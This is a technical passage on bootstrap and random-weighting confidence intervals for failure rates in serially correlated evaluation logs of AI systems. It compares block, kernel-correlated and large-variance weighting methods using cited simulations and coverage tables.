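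(1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j Cov(V_i, V_j) Cov(X_i, X_j)

The true variance is the same sum without the weight covariances as factors. Independent weights multiply every covariance between different episodes by zero. Keeping those covariances requires weights that vary together for nearby episodes.

### The result on the running log

If the running log contains exactly 100 failures, the Bayesian bootstrap distribution of its failure rate is a beta distribution with parameters 100 and 1,900. Its standard deviation is √(0.0475/2,001), or 0.49 percentage points, and its 95% interval is 4.1% to 6.0%. The naive interval was 4.0% to 6.0%, and the correct one was 3.3% to 6.7%. The Bayesian bootstrap interval, like the naive one, contains the true rate in only about 74% of such logs.

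More draws do not help, because they reduce only simulation noise. That noise moves each end of the interval by about 0.04 percentage points with 1,000 draws and about 0.001 with a million. As the number of draws grows, the interval settles at 4.1% to 6.0%.

Simulations show the same failure. Palm and Nagler generated series in which each value shares random noise with the two values before it, and computed 90% intervals with independent weights. They report that the method "fails catastrophically" even under this weak, short-lived dependence. These series have a design effect of 2.3, which implies coverage of about 72% when the series is long. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) also found severe undercoverage for independent weights in every case it simulated.

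Sengupta, Shao and Wang (2015), in *The Dependent Random Weighting*, conclude that exchangeable weights do not work "in general" for dependent data. They still work for an average when the autocovariances sum to zero. For example, the calibrated system described earlier that raises its forecast after each failure has uncorrelated residuals, so independent weights give the right interval for the average residual.

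An evaluator could also multiply the deviations by the square root of the design effect. On the running log, a factor of √3 would give the failure rate an interval of the right width. But this factor can't be obtained from the weights, so the evaluator would have to estimate it from the autocovariances, separately for each statistic.

### Why a credible interval does not escape the problem

A Bayesian credible interval describes what to believe about this one log, given a model, and does not guarantee coverage in repeated studies. But the model behind the Bayesian bootstrap treats the episodes as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. The interval therefore does not describe the beliefs of an evaluator who knows that failures come in bursts.

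In *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, Draper and Guo (2023) explain that, by de Finetti's theorem, a sequence that stays exchangeable however far it continues behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution. They also show that in large samples Efron's bootstrap matches a Bayesian analysis that assumes exchangeability, so calling the bootstrap "frequentist" does not remove the assumption.

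An urn illustrates this assumption. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes the Bayesian bootstrap as a way of predicting future data. If we put the n observed scores in an urn, then repeatedly draw one at random and return it with a copy, the share of failures in the urn approaches a limit. This limit differs each time the whole process is run, and the distribution of the limits is the Bayesian bootstrap's posterior. For the running log, the urn gives a 5% chance that the next episode fails, whatever happened in the last one. If it does fail, the urn's chance for the following episode rises to 101/2,001, or 5.05%, while the true chance is 52.5%.

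Shuffling the log makes its rows exchangeable but, as with repeated tasks, hides the correlation without removing it. A correlation of about 0.001 remains between every pair of rows, and over 1,999 lags this adds up to a design effect of 3.

A different prior does not help much either. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, found that with a fixed prior and a growing random sample, an exact Bayesian analysis and the Bayesian bootstrap become equivalent to first order. More data therefore reduces the prior's influence but does not remove the assumption about how the episodes relate to one another. Rubin warned that both his method and Efron's rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that the results are sensitive to them.

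Bayesian inference can handle correlation if the model includes it. Suppose the evaluator models the running log as a two-state Markov chain, with flat priors on the probability of failure after a clean episode and the probability of failure after a failure. A typical log has about 1,900 clean episodes for estimating the first probability but only 100 failures for estimating the second. Combining the two uncertainties gives the long-run failure rate a posterior standard deviation of about 0.84 points, the same as the correct standard error. This result depends on the Markov chain describing the log well, which a bootstrap with weights correlated over time does not require.

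## Weights that are shared or correlated over time

A bootstrap can reproduce the correlation between nearby episodes if it gives those episodes similar weights. The simplest way is to cut the log into blocks and draw one weight per block. Another is to draw weights whose correlation fades as the time between two episodes grows. Neither method needs a model of how failures follow one another, but the evaluator has to choose the block length or how quickly the correlation fades.

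### One weight per block

Block weighting changes only one part of the Bayesian bootstrap, the drawing of the weights:

1. Cut the log into B blocks of L consecutive episodes.
2. Draw one exponential random number with mean 1 for each block.
3. Give every episode its block's number, then divide by the total over all episodes so that the weights sum to 1.
4. Recompute the score, repeat, and take percentiles as in the Bayesian bootstrap.

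With L = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian bootstrap. With longer blocks, the order of the episodes starts to matter. The following logs each have six episodes and two failures, and the last column uses blocks of two:

| Outcomes | Block means | Standard deviation, independent weights | Standard deviation, block weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 18 points | 24 points |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 18 points | 12 points |
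| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 18 points | 12 points |

Block weighting gives a higher estimate of uncertainty for the first log than for the second because the first log's failures are clustered in time. The third log's failures are also clustered, but a block boundary separates them, so the method does not account for their correlation.

The reweighted mean is a weighted average of the block means m_b, so the variance formula for the Bayesian bootstrap applies with blocks in place of episodes:

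conditional variance = S²/(B + 1), where S² is the average of (m_b − x̄)²

Each squared deviation (m_b − x̄)² equals the sum of the products d_i d_j over all pairs of episodes in the block, divided by L². The formula therefore includes the covariances within blocks and leaves out those between blocks. Two episodes k apart fall into the same block with probability 1 − k/L if the boundaries are placed at random. Writing ρ(k) for the autocorrelation at lag k, the blocks on average capture a design effect of

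1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k), with k running from 1 to L − 1

On the running log this equals 3 − 4(1 − 0.5^L)/L, which approaches the true design effect of 3 as the blocks get longer. But very long blocks also make the interval too narrow, because a few block means vary less around their own average than around the true failure rate, and dividing by B + 1 instead of B shrinks the variance further.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Design effect within blocks | Average design effect in the interval | Coverage at that width |
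|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 5 | 400 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 20 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 200 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 92% |

The last column shows what coverage would be if every log produced an interval of the average width. Actual coverage is somewhat lower because the width varies from log to log.

Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, introduced this scheme as the "block Bayesian bootstrap" to put credible intervals around changing economic relationships. He used two-year blocks and argued that, with a suitable length, blocks of a stationary series are independent draws from one distribution. This is an approximation, because the end of one block is still correlated with the start of the next.

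In practice, Goulet Coulombe replaced the exponential weights with random subsamples of 75% of the data, drawn in blocks, because this is faster and gave nearly identical results for his forecasting models. Using this method for a plain average requires rescaling. Weights that keep 75% of the blocks and drop the rest have a variance of only 1/3 when their mean is 1, so the deviations must be multiplied by √3.

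### Urns that choose blocks

*An urn-based Bayesian block bootstrap* (Cirillo and Muliere, 2013) generates random shares for the blocks with a row of urns, one per block. The procedure starts at the first urn and draws a ball. If the ball is red, that urn's block is selected and the procedure starts again at the first urn. If it is white, the procedure moves to the next urn. The last urn has only red balls, so a block is always selected. The procedure returns each drawn ball with extra balls of the same color, so blocks chosen early tend to be chosen again. Cirillo and Muliere prove that the resulting sequence of blocks is exchangeable.

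The starting numbers of balls represent prior beliefs about the blocks, and it is easy to favor some blocks by accident. In the setting that Cirillo and Muliere call "no prior", every urn except the last starts with equal numbers of red and white balls. The first block then has a 1/2 chance of selection, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. To treat k blocks equally, urn j needs one red ball and k − j white ones. If each drawn ball is also returned with one extra of the same color, the long-run shares of the blocks follow exactly the same distribution as under independent exponential weights. The urns therefore include block weighting as a special case, and are mainly useful to someone with a reason to favor some blocks.

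Cirillo and Muliere compared standard errors for 120 monthly measurements of a river's level, but did not measure coverage. Blocks of 10 months gave a standard error of 0.28, and blocks of 20 gave 0.29. The autoregressive model they consider best for this series gave 0.45, so the blocks may have been too short or too few.

### One weight per user or conversation

Episodes from the same source can also share a weight. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested this on Facebook click records. They repeatedly compared groups of users who had received identical treatment, so about 5% of the comparisons should have appeared significant. With independent weights on two weeks of search data, nearly 50% did, which corresponds to a design effect of about 8. The error rate was close to 5% when each user had one weight.

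Their method also works for logs that are still growing. A hash function turns each user's identifier into the seed of a random number generator, so the same user always gets the same weights and the evaluator does not have to store them. Hashing a conversation's identifier or the date and hour would work the same way.

If two sources of correlation overlap, the evaluator can multiply their weights. For 50 tasks that run every morning and evening, each score could get the product of a task weight and a session weight. When both weights have mean 1 and variance 1, the products for two scores that share only a task or only a session have covariance 1, so the bootstrap keeps both kinds of correlation. Each product has variance 3, so the bootstrap counts each score's own variance three times and makes the interval somewhat too wide.

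Bakshy and Eckles found that such product weights gave mildly conservative intervals. In a simulated experiment where the effect varied between advertisements, weighting users alone gave 87.5% coverage instead of 95%. An evaluator could multiply a user weight by a time-block weight when a deployment log contains both returning users and server outages.

### Weights whose correlation fades with time

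Dependent random weighting, the method of Sengupta and colleagues, removes the block boundaries. Let t_i be the time of episode i. The weights come from these steps:

1. Choose a block length L and a kernel W, a function that equals 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. The Bartlett kernel, for example, is a triangle: W(x) = 1 − |x|.
2. Draw normal variables Y_i with mean 0 and variance 1, such that Y_i and Y_j have correlation W((t_i − t_j)/L).
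3. Compute Z_i = (Y_i + c)², with c² = 1 + √2.
4. Divide each Z_i by the sum of all of them to get the weights.

Squaring makes the weights positive. Setting c² = 1 + √2 makes the usual scaling factor equal to 1, because Z_i has mean c² + 1 and variance 4c² + 2, and at this value the mean equals the standard deviation. The correlation between two raw weights is about 0.83W + 0.17W², so it fades at nearly the same rate as the kernel. For evenly spaced episodes and the Bartlett kernel, step 2 consists of drawing a series of independent normal variables, adding up each run of L consecutive ones, and dividing each sum by √L.

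With L = 20 and the Bartlett kernel, these weights capture a design effect of 2.77 on the running log. Blocks of 20 capture almost the same amount because they keep, on average, a share 1 − k/L of the covariance at lag k, which matches the triangular shape of the Bartlett kernel. A kernel that is flat near zero keeps more of the covariance between close neighbors. For example, the Parzen kernel, a smooth bell-shaped curve, captures 2.84 with the same L.

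The main advantage of dependent random weighting is that it needs only the time between episodes. Deployment logs often have busy hours and quiet nights, so a block of 20 episodes might cover one minute or half a day, and blocks of equal duration would contain very different numbers of episodes. If step 2 uses time stamps, L is a length of time, such as two hours, and the rest of the method stays the same.

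Sengupta and colleagues prove that the method works for a mean when observation times are irregular. Their theorem assumes that the times are independent random draws from a density that is positive everywhere in a lengthening period, and that L grows more slowly than both √n and the length of that period. The times also have to be unrelated to the scores. An agent that retries immediately after each failure violates this assumption, because its failures add episodes when it is doing badly.

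### Weights that can be negative

Dependent random weighting developed from the dependent wild bootstrap, which Shao (2010) introduced in *The dependent wild bootstrap*. This earlier method replaces each score X_t with

X̄ + (X_t − X̄) ε_t

where the multipliers ε_t have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation that fades with time. For a mean, this amounts to giving each episode a weight of 1 + ε_t. If the multipliers are normal, about 16% of these weights are negative.

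For a failure rate based on many episodes, the two methods barely differ. Sengupta and colleagues show that their method's deviation equals the wild bootstrap's deviation divided by 1 + U, where U reflects the random variation in the total weight. On the running log with L = 20, U has a standard deviation of about 0.1. But negative weights can produce a negative failure rate in a short log, or make the estimated share of scores below 10 larger than the share below 11.

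Palm and Nagler also use normal weights, in a method for logs that are still growing. Each weight is computed from the previous one:

V_i = 1 + r_i (V_{i−1} − 1) + √(1 − r_i²) × ζ_i, with r_i = 1 − i^(−β)

Here ζ_i is a fresh standard normal draw and β is a number between 0 and 1/2. As i increases, r_i approaches 1, so the weights stay similar over longer stretches. Palm and Nagler show that β = √2 − 1, about 0.41, gives the most accurate variance estimate in large samples. With this β, the correlation between weights lasts for about 23 episodes by episode 2,000. These weights account for a design effect of about 2.7, averaged over the running log.

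The method updates every reweighted mean as an episode arrives, without revisiting earlier data. A block method must redraw all its weights whenever the block length increases. In Palm and Nagler's test, one such update took 20 seconds after only about 1,700 observations, while updates with their method took milliseconds. Their variance estimate is slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error that shrinks as n^(−0.59), compared with n^(−0.67) for blocks.

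Palm and Nagler would prefer positive weights for scores that cannot be negative, but leave the proof to future work. Squaring their normal variables, as in dependent random weighting, would make the weights positive, but Sengupta and colleagues' proof would not apply. It requires weights more than L apart to be independent, and autoregressive weights never become fully independent.

### What the theorems cover

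The main theorem on dependent random weighting concerns smooth functions of means. These are statistics of the form θ̂ = H(X̄), where X̄ may be a list of several averages. A failure rate, an average calibration residual and the number of failures per tool call all have this form. For evenly spaced episodes, the theorem requires the following:

- **Scores:** The series is stationary, and its dependence fades fast enough. The mixing coefficient α(j) measures how far events more than j episodes apart are from being independent. For some δ ≥ 2, the sum of α(j)^(δ/(2+δ)) over all j has to be finite, and so does the average of |X|^(2+δ). A further condition limits the joint dependence among groups of four scores, and the long-run variance must not be zero.
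- **Statistic:** H has a nonzero gradient at the true means, and its slope changes smoothly around them.
- **Weights:** They are independent of the scores, their correlation follows a kernel, and the raw weights have a finite moment of order 2 + δ.
- **Block length:** L grows without limit, but L/n^(δ/(2+2δ)) goes to zero.

Write P* for probabilities over the random weights with the log held fixed, and θ* for the reweighted statistic. The conclusion is that

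max over x of |P(√n(θ̂ − θ) ≤ x) − P*(√n(θ* − θ̂) × scaling factor ≤ x)|

goes to zero in probability. The distribution of the reweighted statistics thus converges to the distribution of the real estimation error.

The running log meets these conditions for every δ because its scores are 0 or 1 and its correlation halves with each episode. L may therefore grow as n raised to any power below 1/2. With heavy-tailed scores that allow only δ = 2, L must grow more slowly than n^(1/3).

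Sengupta and colleagues could not prove that the variance of the reweighted statistics also converges. In principle, a few draws in which the weights sum to nearly zero could dominate the variance. This problem did not appear in their simulations, but percentiles are the safer choice because the theorem covers them directly.

The theorem does not apply to medians and other quantiles, because they are not smooth functions of means. Sengupta and colleagues say their method can handle the median, but support this only with simulations. Their claim that the wild bootstrap cannot handle it is too strong. Doukhan, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove in *Dependent wild bootstrap for the empirical process* that an adapted wild bootstrap works for quantiles, despite its negative weights. Their proof needs a somewhat stronger condition on the dependence and a continuous distribution with positive density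 at the quantile. Its only conditions on L are that L grows without limit and L/n goes to zero. This result would suit response times, but not scores that take only a few values.

Palm and Nagler's proof covers smooth functions of means and requires finite eighth moments. Goulet Coulombe's argument for block weighting is informal, but the variance formula above provides much of the missing justification for a mean, because S²/(B + 1) approaches the long-run variance divided by n if both the length and the number of blocks grow.

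### Choosing the block length

Short blocks leave out covariances, and long blocks are few in number, which makes the estimated variance noisy. For the usual overlapping blocks, the two errors in the estimated long-run variance σ² are approximately

bias = −G/L, with G = 2 × Σ k γ(k)

noise variance = (4/3) × (L/n) × σ⁴

Minimizing the squared bias plus the noise variance gives

L = [2G²n / ((4/3)σ⁴)]^(1/3)

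The best block length therefore grows as n^(1/3). On the running log, G is 4 and σ² is 3 in units of the ordinary variance, so L is about 17. With separate blocks, the 4/3 becomes 2 because fewer blocks are available, and L is about 15.

*Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap* (Politis and White, 2004) turns this formula into an automatic rule that estimates G and σ² from the log's autocorrelations. The rule first finds the lag after which five autocorrelations in a row are smaller than 2√(log₁₀ n / n), which is 0.08 for 2,000 episodes. It then uses the autocorrelations up to twice that lag, gradually reducing their influence over the second half of the range. With the running log's true autocorrelations, the rule gives a block length of about 16.

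In 2009, Patton, Politis and White corrected the block-length rule for the stationary bootstrap, which uses blocks of random length. The original rule used a wrong formula for that method's noise. The correction replaces 4/3 with 2 for the stationary bootstrap and leaves the rule for fixed-length blocks unchanged. Evaluators who use random-length blocks should check that their software includes the correction.

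The rule can fail badly when correlation is weak but lasts long. In the earlier example, the autocorrelation is 0.05 at each of the first 40 lags. These values are all below the cutoff of 0.08, so the rule tends to give blocks of only a few episodes, while the formula with the true autocorrelations gives a length of 93. An evaluator who knows that outages last an hour should use blocks much longer than an hour, even if the rule gives a shorter length. Plotting the interval's width against L also helps, because if the width keeps increasing, the blocks are still too short.

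The best growth rate is n^(1/5) in two other situations. For a kernel that is flat near zero, such as Parzen's, the bias shrinks as 1/L² instead of 1/L, so the same minimization gives n^(1/5). Hall, Horowitz and Jing (1995), in *On blocking rules for the bootstrap with dependent data*, found that the best rate with blocks is n^(1/3) for estimating a variance, but n^(1/5) for estimating the two-sided distribution that a symmetric confidence interval uses.

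These rates determine how much to adjust a length as the log grows, but not the length itself. If 15 is right for 2,000 episodes, the length for 16,000 episodes is 30 under the first rate and 23 under the second.

### Coverage in finite logs

Even with the right block length, the interval's width varies from log to log. If the block means were normally distributed, a variance estimate from 100 blocks would typically be off by 14%. On the running log it is typically off by about 28%, because most blocks of 20 contain no failures and a few contain many. Allowing for this noise lowers the coverage with blocks of 20 from 94% to about 93%.

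Palm and Nagler's simulations provide the best direct evidence for a series with this autocorrelation. The simulation they describe as having medium-term dependence has almost exactly the same autocorrelations as the running log (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on). Both their online weights and a version of block weighting with L near n^(1/3) gave close to the intended 90% coverage. The simulated scores were normally distributed, however, which is an easier case than rare failures.

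Coverage was much worse in the simulations by Sengupta and colleagues. They generated 200 irregularly spaced observations over periods of 18 or 36 time units, with correlation that faded at three different speeds. Even with the best of ten block lengths, chosen in hindsight, the 95% intervals contained the true median only 72% to 90% of the time.

The six settings look less mysterious if we convert them to effective sample sizes for the mean. Observations that are close together in a short period add little information, and the 200 of them are equivalent to between 5 and 31 independent ones:

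| Effective sample size | Best coverage, median | Best coverage, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 69% |
| 9 | 81–82% | 78% |
| 17 | 86–87% | 84–86% |
| 31 | 90% | 88% |

Coverage rises steadily with the effective sample size. (According to the article's text, coverage improves as the period gets shorter, but its tables show the opposite.) The running log has an effective sample size of 667, so these figures do not suggest that its intervals would cover as poorly, but they do apply to a log in which a few long outages produced most of the failures.

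No choice of L can solve the problem when the effective sample is so small, because blocks long enough to contain the correlation are too few to estimate a variance. Even if the block means are independent and normal, so that short blocks cause no bias, a block-weighted 95% interval covers the true value only 92% of the time with 20 blocks, 89% with 10 and 82% with 5. These figures treat the bootstrap distribution as normal.

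Dependent random weighting was less sensitive than the block bootstrap to a block length that was too long. In the hardest setting, its coverage for the mean at the longest block length was 64%, compared with 48% for a block bootstrap adapted to irregular times.

### Calibrating for the block length

The standard theory assumes that L is a negligible fraction of the log. *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap* (Shao and Politis, 2013) instead treats b = L/n as a fixed number, such as 0.1. The bootstrap's p-values are then not uniformly distributed even when the null hypothesis is true. For a mean, their distribution depends only on b, so it can be tabulated by simulation. For example, if 5% of the p-values fall below 0.02, a nominal 98% interval has 95% coverage.

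Shao and Politis tested this on series of 100 observations with lag-one autocorrelations of up to 0.8. Ordinary block intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially when dependence was stronger. Calibrated intervals were only slightly wider and had coverage closer to 95%, except on a negatively correlated series, where their coverage was higher than intended. Shao and Politis used resampled blocks in these tests and did not extend the method to the dependent wild bootstrap. Sengupta and colleagues likewise name calibration as future work.

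For block weighting of a mean with separate blocks, the calibration has a simple form. If the blocks are long, their means behave like B independent normal variables, so Student's t distribution applies:

interval = x̄ ± t × S/√(B − 1)

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. This interval is wider than the uncalibrated one by 2% with 100 blocks, 12% with 20 and 28% with 10. It corrects for having few blocks but not for blocks that are too short. With blocks of 5 on the running log, the interval is only 0.6% wider, although the design effect is still 2.2 instead of 3.

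### Studentizing

Error also arises because the estimated standard error rises and falls with the estimate. If the running log's failure share comes out at 3.5% and the design effect is still 3, the estimated standard error is 0.71 points and the interval runs from 2.1% to 4.9%, which misses the true 5%. A share of 6.5% is equally far from the truth, but its estimated standard error is 0.95 points, so its interval is wider, running from 4.6% to 8.4%, and contains 5%.

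Studentizing takes this into account by dividing each error by its own standard error. Romano and Wolf (2002), in *Improved Nonparametric Confidence Intervals in Time Series Regressions*, describe the procedure for resampled blocks:

1. Estimate the statistic θ̂ and its standard error σ̂ from the original log, using a kernel estimate of the long-run variance.
2. For each bootstrap sample, compute the statistic θ* and a standard error σ* from the spread of the blocks in that sample.
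3. Record |θ* − θ̂|/σ* and find its 95th percentile, c.
4. Report θ̂ ± c × σ̂.

The two standard errors use different formulas because the resampled blocks are independent of one another, while dependence in the original log continues across block boundaries.

Romano and Wolf report that the plain block bootstrap had done no better than the normal formula in time-series regressions, and they attribute this to the lack of studentization. Studentizing makes the error in the approximated distribution shrink almost as fast as n^(−3/4), instead of more slowly than n^(−1/2). This improves one-sided limits, such as "the failure rate is below 7%". For two-sided intervals, they recommend the symmetric form above over separate percentiles for each end. Their simulations support this, but they had no formal proof for their setting.

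These results concern resampled blocks, and the proofs do not automatically carry over to exponential or kernel-correlated weights. An evaluator who wants a method with a proof for a mean can resample blocks instead of reweighting them. Studentizing can also partly correct the error from short blocks, because the interval takes its scale from σ̂. If the kernel estimate uses lags longer than the blocks, it can include covariances that the blocks leave out.

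## One reweighting with large-variance weights

Block weights and correlated weights reproduce the correlation in a log, so they fail if the correlation lasts longer than any usable block. The evaluator can assume much less about the correlation by reweighting the log only once, with independent weights that vary so much that their noise outweighs the error due to correlation. The evaluator knows the size of this noise and can build an interval from it, but the interval is much wider and its position depends on a random draw.

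### The procedure

*New robust confidence intervals for the mean under dependence* (Longla and Peligrad, 2018) introduced the method for a mean. The evaluator draws an independent random number X for each episode, for example from a normal distribution, and gives the episode the weight K(X/h), where K is a bell-shaped curve and h is a small number called the bandwidth. Episodes whose X is close to zero get large weights, and most others get almost none. The evaluator uses a smaller h for a longer log, so a smaller share of the episodes gets substantial weight.

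Hamadou, Longla and colleagues (2026), in *Random weighting inference for linear regression under serial dependence of unknown form*, extended the method to regression, which estimates how a score depends on other variables, such as task length. A mean is a regression with only an intercept. The weights can follow any non-negative distribution with mean 1, and what matters most is their second moment τ, the average squared weight. The simplest version for a mean has four steps:

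1. Choose τ, for example √n.
2. Keep each episode with probability 1/τ, independently of the others. Kept episodes get weight τ and the rest get 0.
3. Compute the weighted mean, which is the plain mean of the kept episodes.
4. Report the weighted mean ± 1.96 × √(τs²/n), where s² is the ordinary variance of the scores in the whole log.

The interval is as wide as one from n/τ independent episodes, so n/τ is the equivalent subsample size. Hamadou and colleagues call this the effective sample size, but it depends on the weights, not on the correlation in the log. In the running log, the evaluator keeps about √2,000, or 45, of the 2,000 episodes. Neighboring kept episodes are typically dozens of episodes apart, and at that distance the correlation has almost vanished.

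Longla and Peligrad's main estimator divides by the expected total weight instead of the actual total, so the width of its interval depends on the average squared score, not on the variance. For a system that fails in 5% of episodes, the interval for the success rate would be 4.4 times as wide as that for the failure rate, although both rates contain the same information. Dividing by the actual total, as in step 3, avoids this.

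### The variance identity

Let y_t be the scores, μ their true mean and ȳ the plain mean of the log. Apart from a factor close to 1, the error of the weighted mean is

(1/n) × Σ w_t (y_t − μ) = (1/n) × Σ (w_t − 1)(y_t − μ) + (ȳ − μ)

The first term on the right is the noise from the weights. For a fixed log it averages to zero, and because the weights are independent with variance τ − 1, its variance is (τ − 1)/n² times the sum of the squared deviations (y_t − μ)². Averaged over logs, this is (τ − 1)γ(0)/n, where γ(0) is the ordinary variance of one score. The noise averages to zero for every log, so it is uncorrelated with ȳ − μ, and the two variances add up:

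n × Var(weighted mean) = (τ − 1) × γ(0) + n × Var(ȳ)

Only the last term depends on the correlation between episodes. If τ is large enough, that term hardly matters, and the only autocovariance we have to estimate for the interval is γ(0), which is easy. Unlike the Bayesian bootstrap's interval, this one describes the error of the weighted mean, not of ȳ, and most of that error comes from the weights.

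The interval uses the variance τγ(0)/n. Relative to this, the true variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (design effect − 1)/τ

### When the interval is valid

For the interval to have the right coverage in long logs, the plain mean's error must become negligible compared with the noise:

√(n/τ) × (ȳ − μ) → 0 in probability

Longla and Peligrad showed that a condition of this kind is sufficient for the weighted mean to have the intended normal distribution. Hamadou and colleagues proved that it is also necessary if τ and n/τ both grow without limit. When the long-run variance is finite, any τ that grows more slowly than n meets the condition.

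The series must also be stationary and ergodic, meaning that averages over one long log converge to the true averages. Under these assumptions, a suitable τ always exists, but its value depends on the unknown variance of ȳ.

The normal distribution comes from the weights, so the scores need not satisfy a central limit theorem. Longla and Peligrad give the example of a Markov chain whose signs form a series of +1s and −1s, much like passes and failures. No rescaling makes the average of these signs approximately normal, but the method still works if h shrinks fast enough. Davydov and Tempelman (2022), in *Randomized limit theorems for stationary ergodic random processes and fields*, obtained similar results for every stationary ergodic process with finite variance by sampling the process at random times.

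### The price on the running log

The running log has a design effect of 3. The coverage below follows from the variance formula and assumes that the weighted mean is normally distributed:

| τ | Equivalent subsample size | Expected failures kept | Half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive interval) | 2,000 | 100 | 0.96 points | 74% |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 2.1 points | 90% |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 4.3 points | 94% |
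| 45 | 45 | 2.2 | 6.4 points | 94.5% |

With τ = √n, the half-width is 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a correct interval that accounts for the correlation. Even with τ = 5, the interval is wider and has lower coverage than one based on blocks of 20 episodes. Large-variance weighting is a poor choice when correlation fades within a few episodes.

The normal approximation is also poor when only about two failures are expected among the kept episodes. If the log contains exactly 100 failures, about 10% of draws keep none of them, and the interval then runs from −6.4% to 6.4%. It contains the true failure rate of 5% only because its width is computed from the whole log; a variance computed from the kept episodes would be zero. Across all draws, the interval misses the true rate about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Every miss is too high, because even an estimate of zero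 gives an upper end of 6.4%.

The choice τ = √n comes from a closely related method in *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Resampled Statistics* (Leung, 2020), which averages R scores drawn at random with replacement. The remaining effect of correlation is of order √(R/n), and the interval's width is of order 1/√R. Their sum is smallest at R = √n, a choice Leung describes as a heuristic.

Leung's simulations show that this reduces statistical power. In one, 200 people belonged to 100 families, and scores were correlated within families. The true mean was 1, and the tests were applied to the false hypothesis that it was 1.5. A standard test with clustering by family rejected this hypothesis in 98% of simulations, while Leung's test with 14 draws rejected it in 28%. A version that multiplies the scores in randomly drawn pairs rejected it in 73%.

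Strong correlation can still overwhelm the noise. Leung also simulated 1,200 people in 30 cities, with correlation within each city. A test that should have rejected the true mean 5% of the time rejected it 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the number of draws. With 10 cities, the rejection rate was 18% to 29%. These figures fit the variance formula. If half of the variance comes from the city, the design effects are about 20 and 60, which imply error rates of about 12% and 24% with √n draws.

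### Long memory

Large-variance weighting is more useful when correlation fades so slowly that the autocovariances sum to infinity. Under such long memory, the autocovariance at a long lag k is proportional to k^(2d − 1), where the memory order d lies between 0 and 1/2. If d is 0.2, multiplying the lag by 100 reduces the correlation by a factor of only 16, whereas in the running log the correlation falls by a factor of about 1,000 over ten episodes.

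With long memory, n × Var(ȳ) grows in proportion to n^(2d), so the design effect has no limit and the naive interval gets worse as the log gets longer. The validity condition becomes

τ/n^(2d) → ∞

The choice τ = √n meets this condition only if d is below 1/4. For stronger memory, Hamadou and colleagues estimate d from the slow fluctuations in the data and set τ = n^a, where a is 2d + 0.1, limited to the range 0.5 to 0.9. The interval's width then does depend on an estimate of the correlation, but only of how slowly it fades.

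This estimate can be very inaccurate in short logs. Hamadou and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with geometrically fading correlation and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. This is not long memory, but the rule often classified it as such and gave an average a of 0.88. The intervals were 3.8 times as long as with τ = √n, and the equivalent subsample size was only about 2.

Longla and Peligrad provide little evidence on coverage under long memory. With d = 0.09, 96 of 100 nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean. With d = 0.49 and 500 observations, 92 of 100 nominal 90% intervals contained it, but the bandwidth in that test implies an equivalent subsample size below 2, so the intervals were too wide to be informative.

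Estimating a slope can require less noise than estimating a mean. Suppose an evaluator regresses failures on task length. The noise required for the slope depends on the memory of the product of two deviations, that of task length from its average and that of the outcome from the regression's prediction. If the two deviations are independent of each other and each has a memory order of 0.3, their product has a memory order of only 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the tasks come in shuffled order, the product has short memory no matter how slowly the correlation between failures fades.

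### Comparison with self-normalized and cosine intervals

Hamadou and colleagues compared their method with two that use the plain estimate and are meant to account for the correlation. The cosine method estimates the long-run variance by measuring how strongly the data follow a set of slow cosine waves. The self-normalized method, also by Shao, scales the error by how much the estimate fluctuates as more of the log is included. Both use critical values that assume short memory.

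The researchers simulated 1,000 series for each setting. In the table, the intercept plays the role of a mean, and each cell gives the coverage of 95% intervals with 1,000 and then 64,000 observations:

| Quantity and memory order | Random weighting | Self-normalized | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept, 0.1 | 93.4% → 94.8% | 91.8% → 90.3% | 87.2% → 67.0% |
| Intercept, 0.2 | 89.8% → 91.1% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 65.4% → 42.6% |
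| Intercept, 0.2, skewed errors | 88.6% → 92.5% | 82.1% → 79.0% | 66.4% → 48.0% |
| Intercept, 0.3 | 79.6% → 89.2% | 74.8% → 72.6% | 46.4% → 22.5% |
| Slope, 0.2 | 89.7% → 94.4% | 93.9% → 93.8% | 87.5% → 73.6% |

At a memory order of 0.2 and 64,000 observations, random-weighting intervals contain the true value 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 43% to 74% for the cosine method. The cosine method gets worse with more data because the variance of a mean comes mostly from the slowest waves. At this sample size, the method averages over 640 waves, most of which are too fast to show the full variance. The self-normalized method does much better than the cosine method and matches random weighting for the slope.

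Random weighting gains its advantage by using the data very inefficiently. At memory orders of 0.1 and 0.2, its equivalent subsample size is only about 110 to 250 out of 64,000. Even so, it converges slowly, and its coverage is still below 90% at a memory order of 0.3.

The same researchers tested the methods on 25 years of daily wind speeds recorded at seven Irish weather stations. They took the square root of each speed and removed the seasonal cycle. They cut the records into blocks of one to four years, computed a 95% interval for the mean from each block, and checked whether it contained the 25-year mean. Intervals computed as if days were independent contained it in 43% of one-year blocks and 38% of four-year blocks. Between the same two block lengths, coverage fell from 80% to 67% for the cosine method and from 87% to 74% for the self-normalized method. Random weighting stayed at 89%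 to 90% for every block length.

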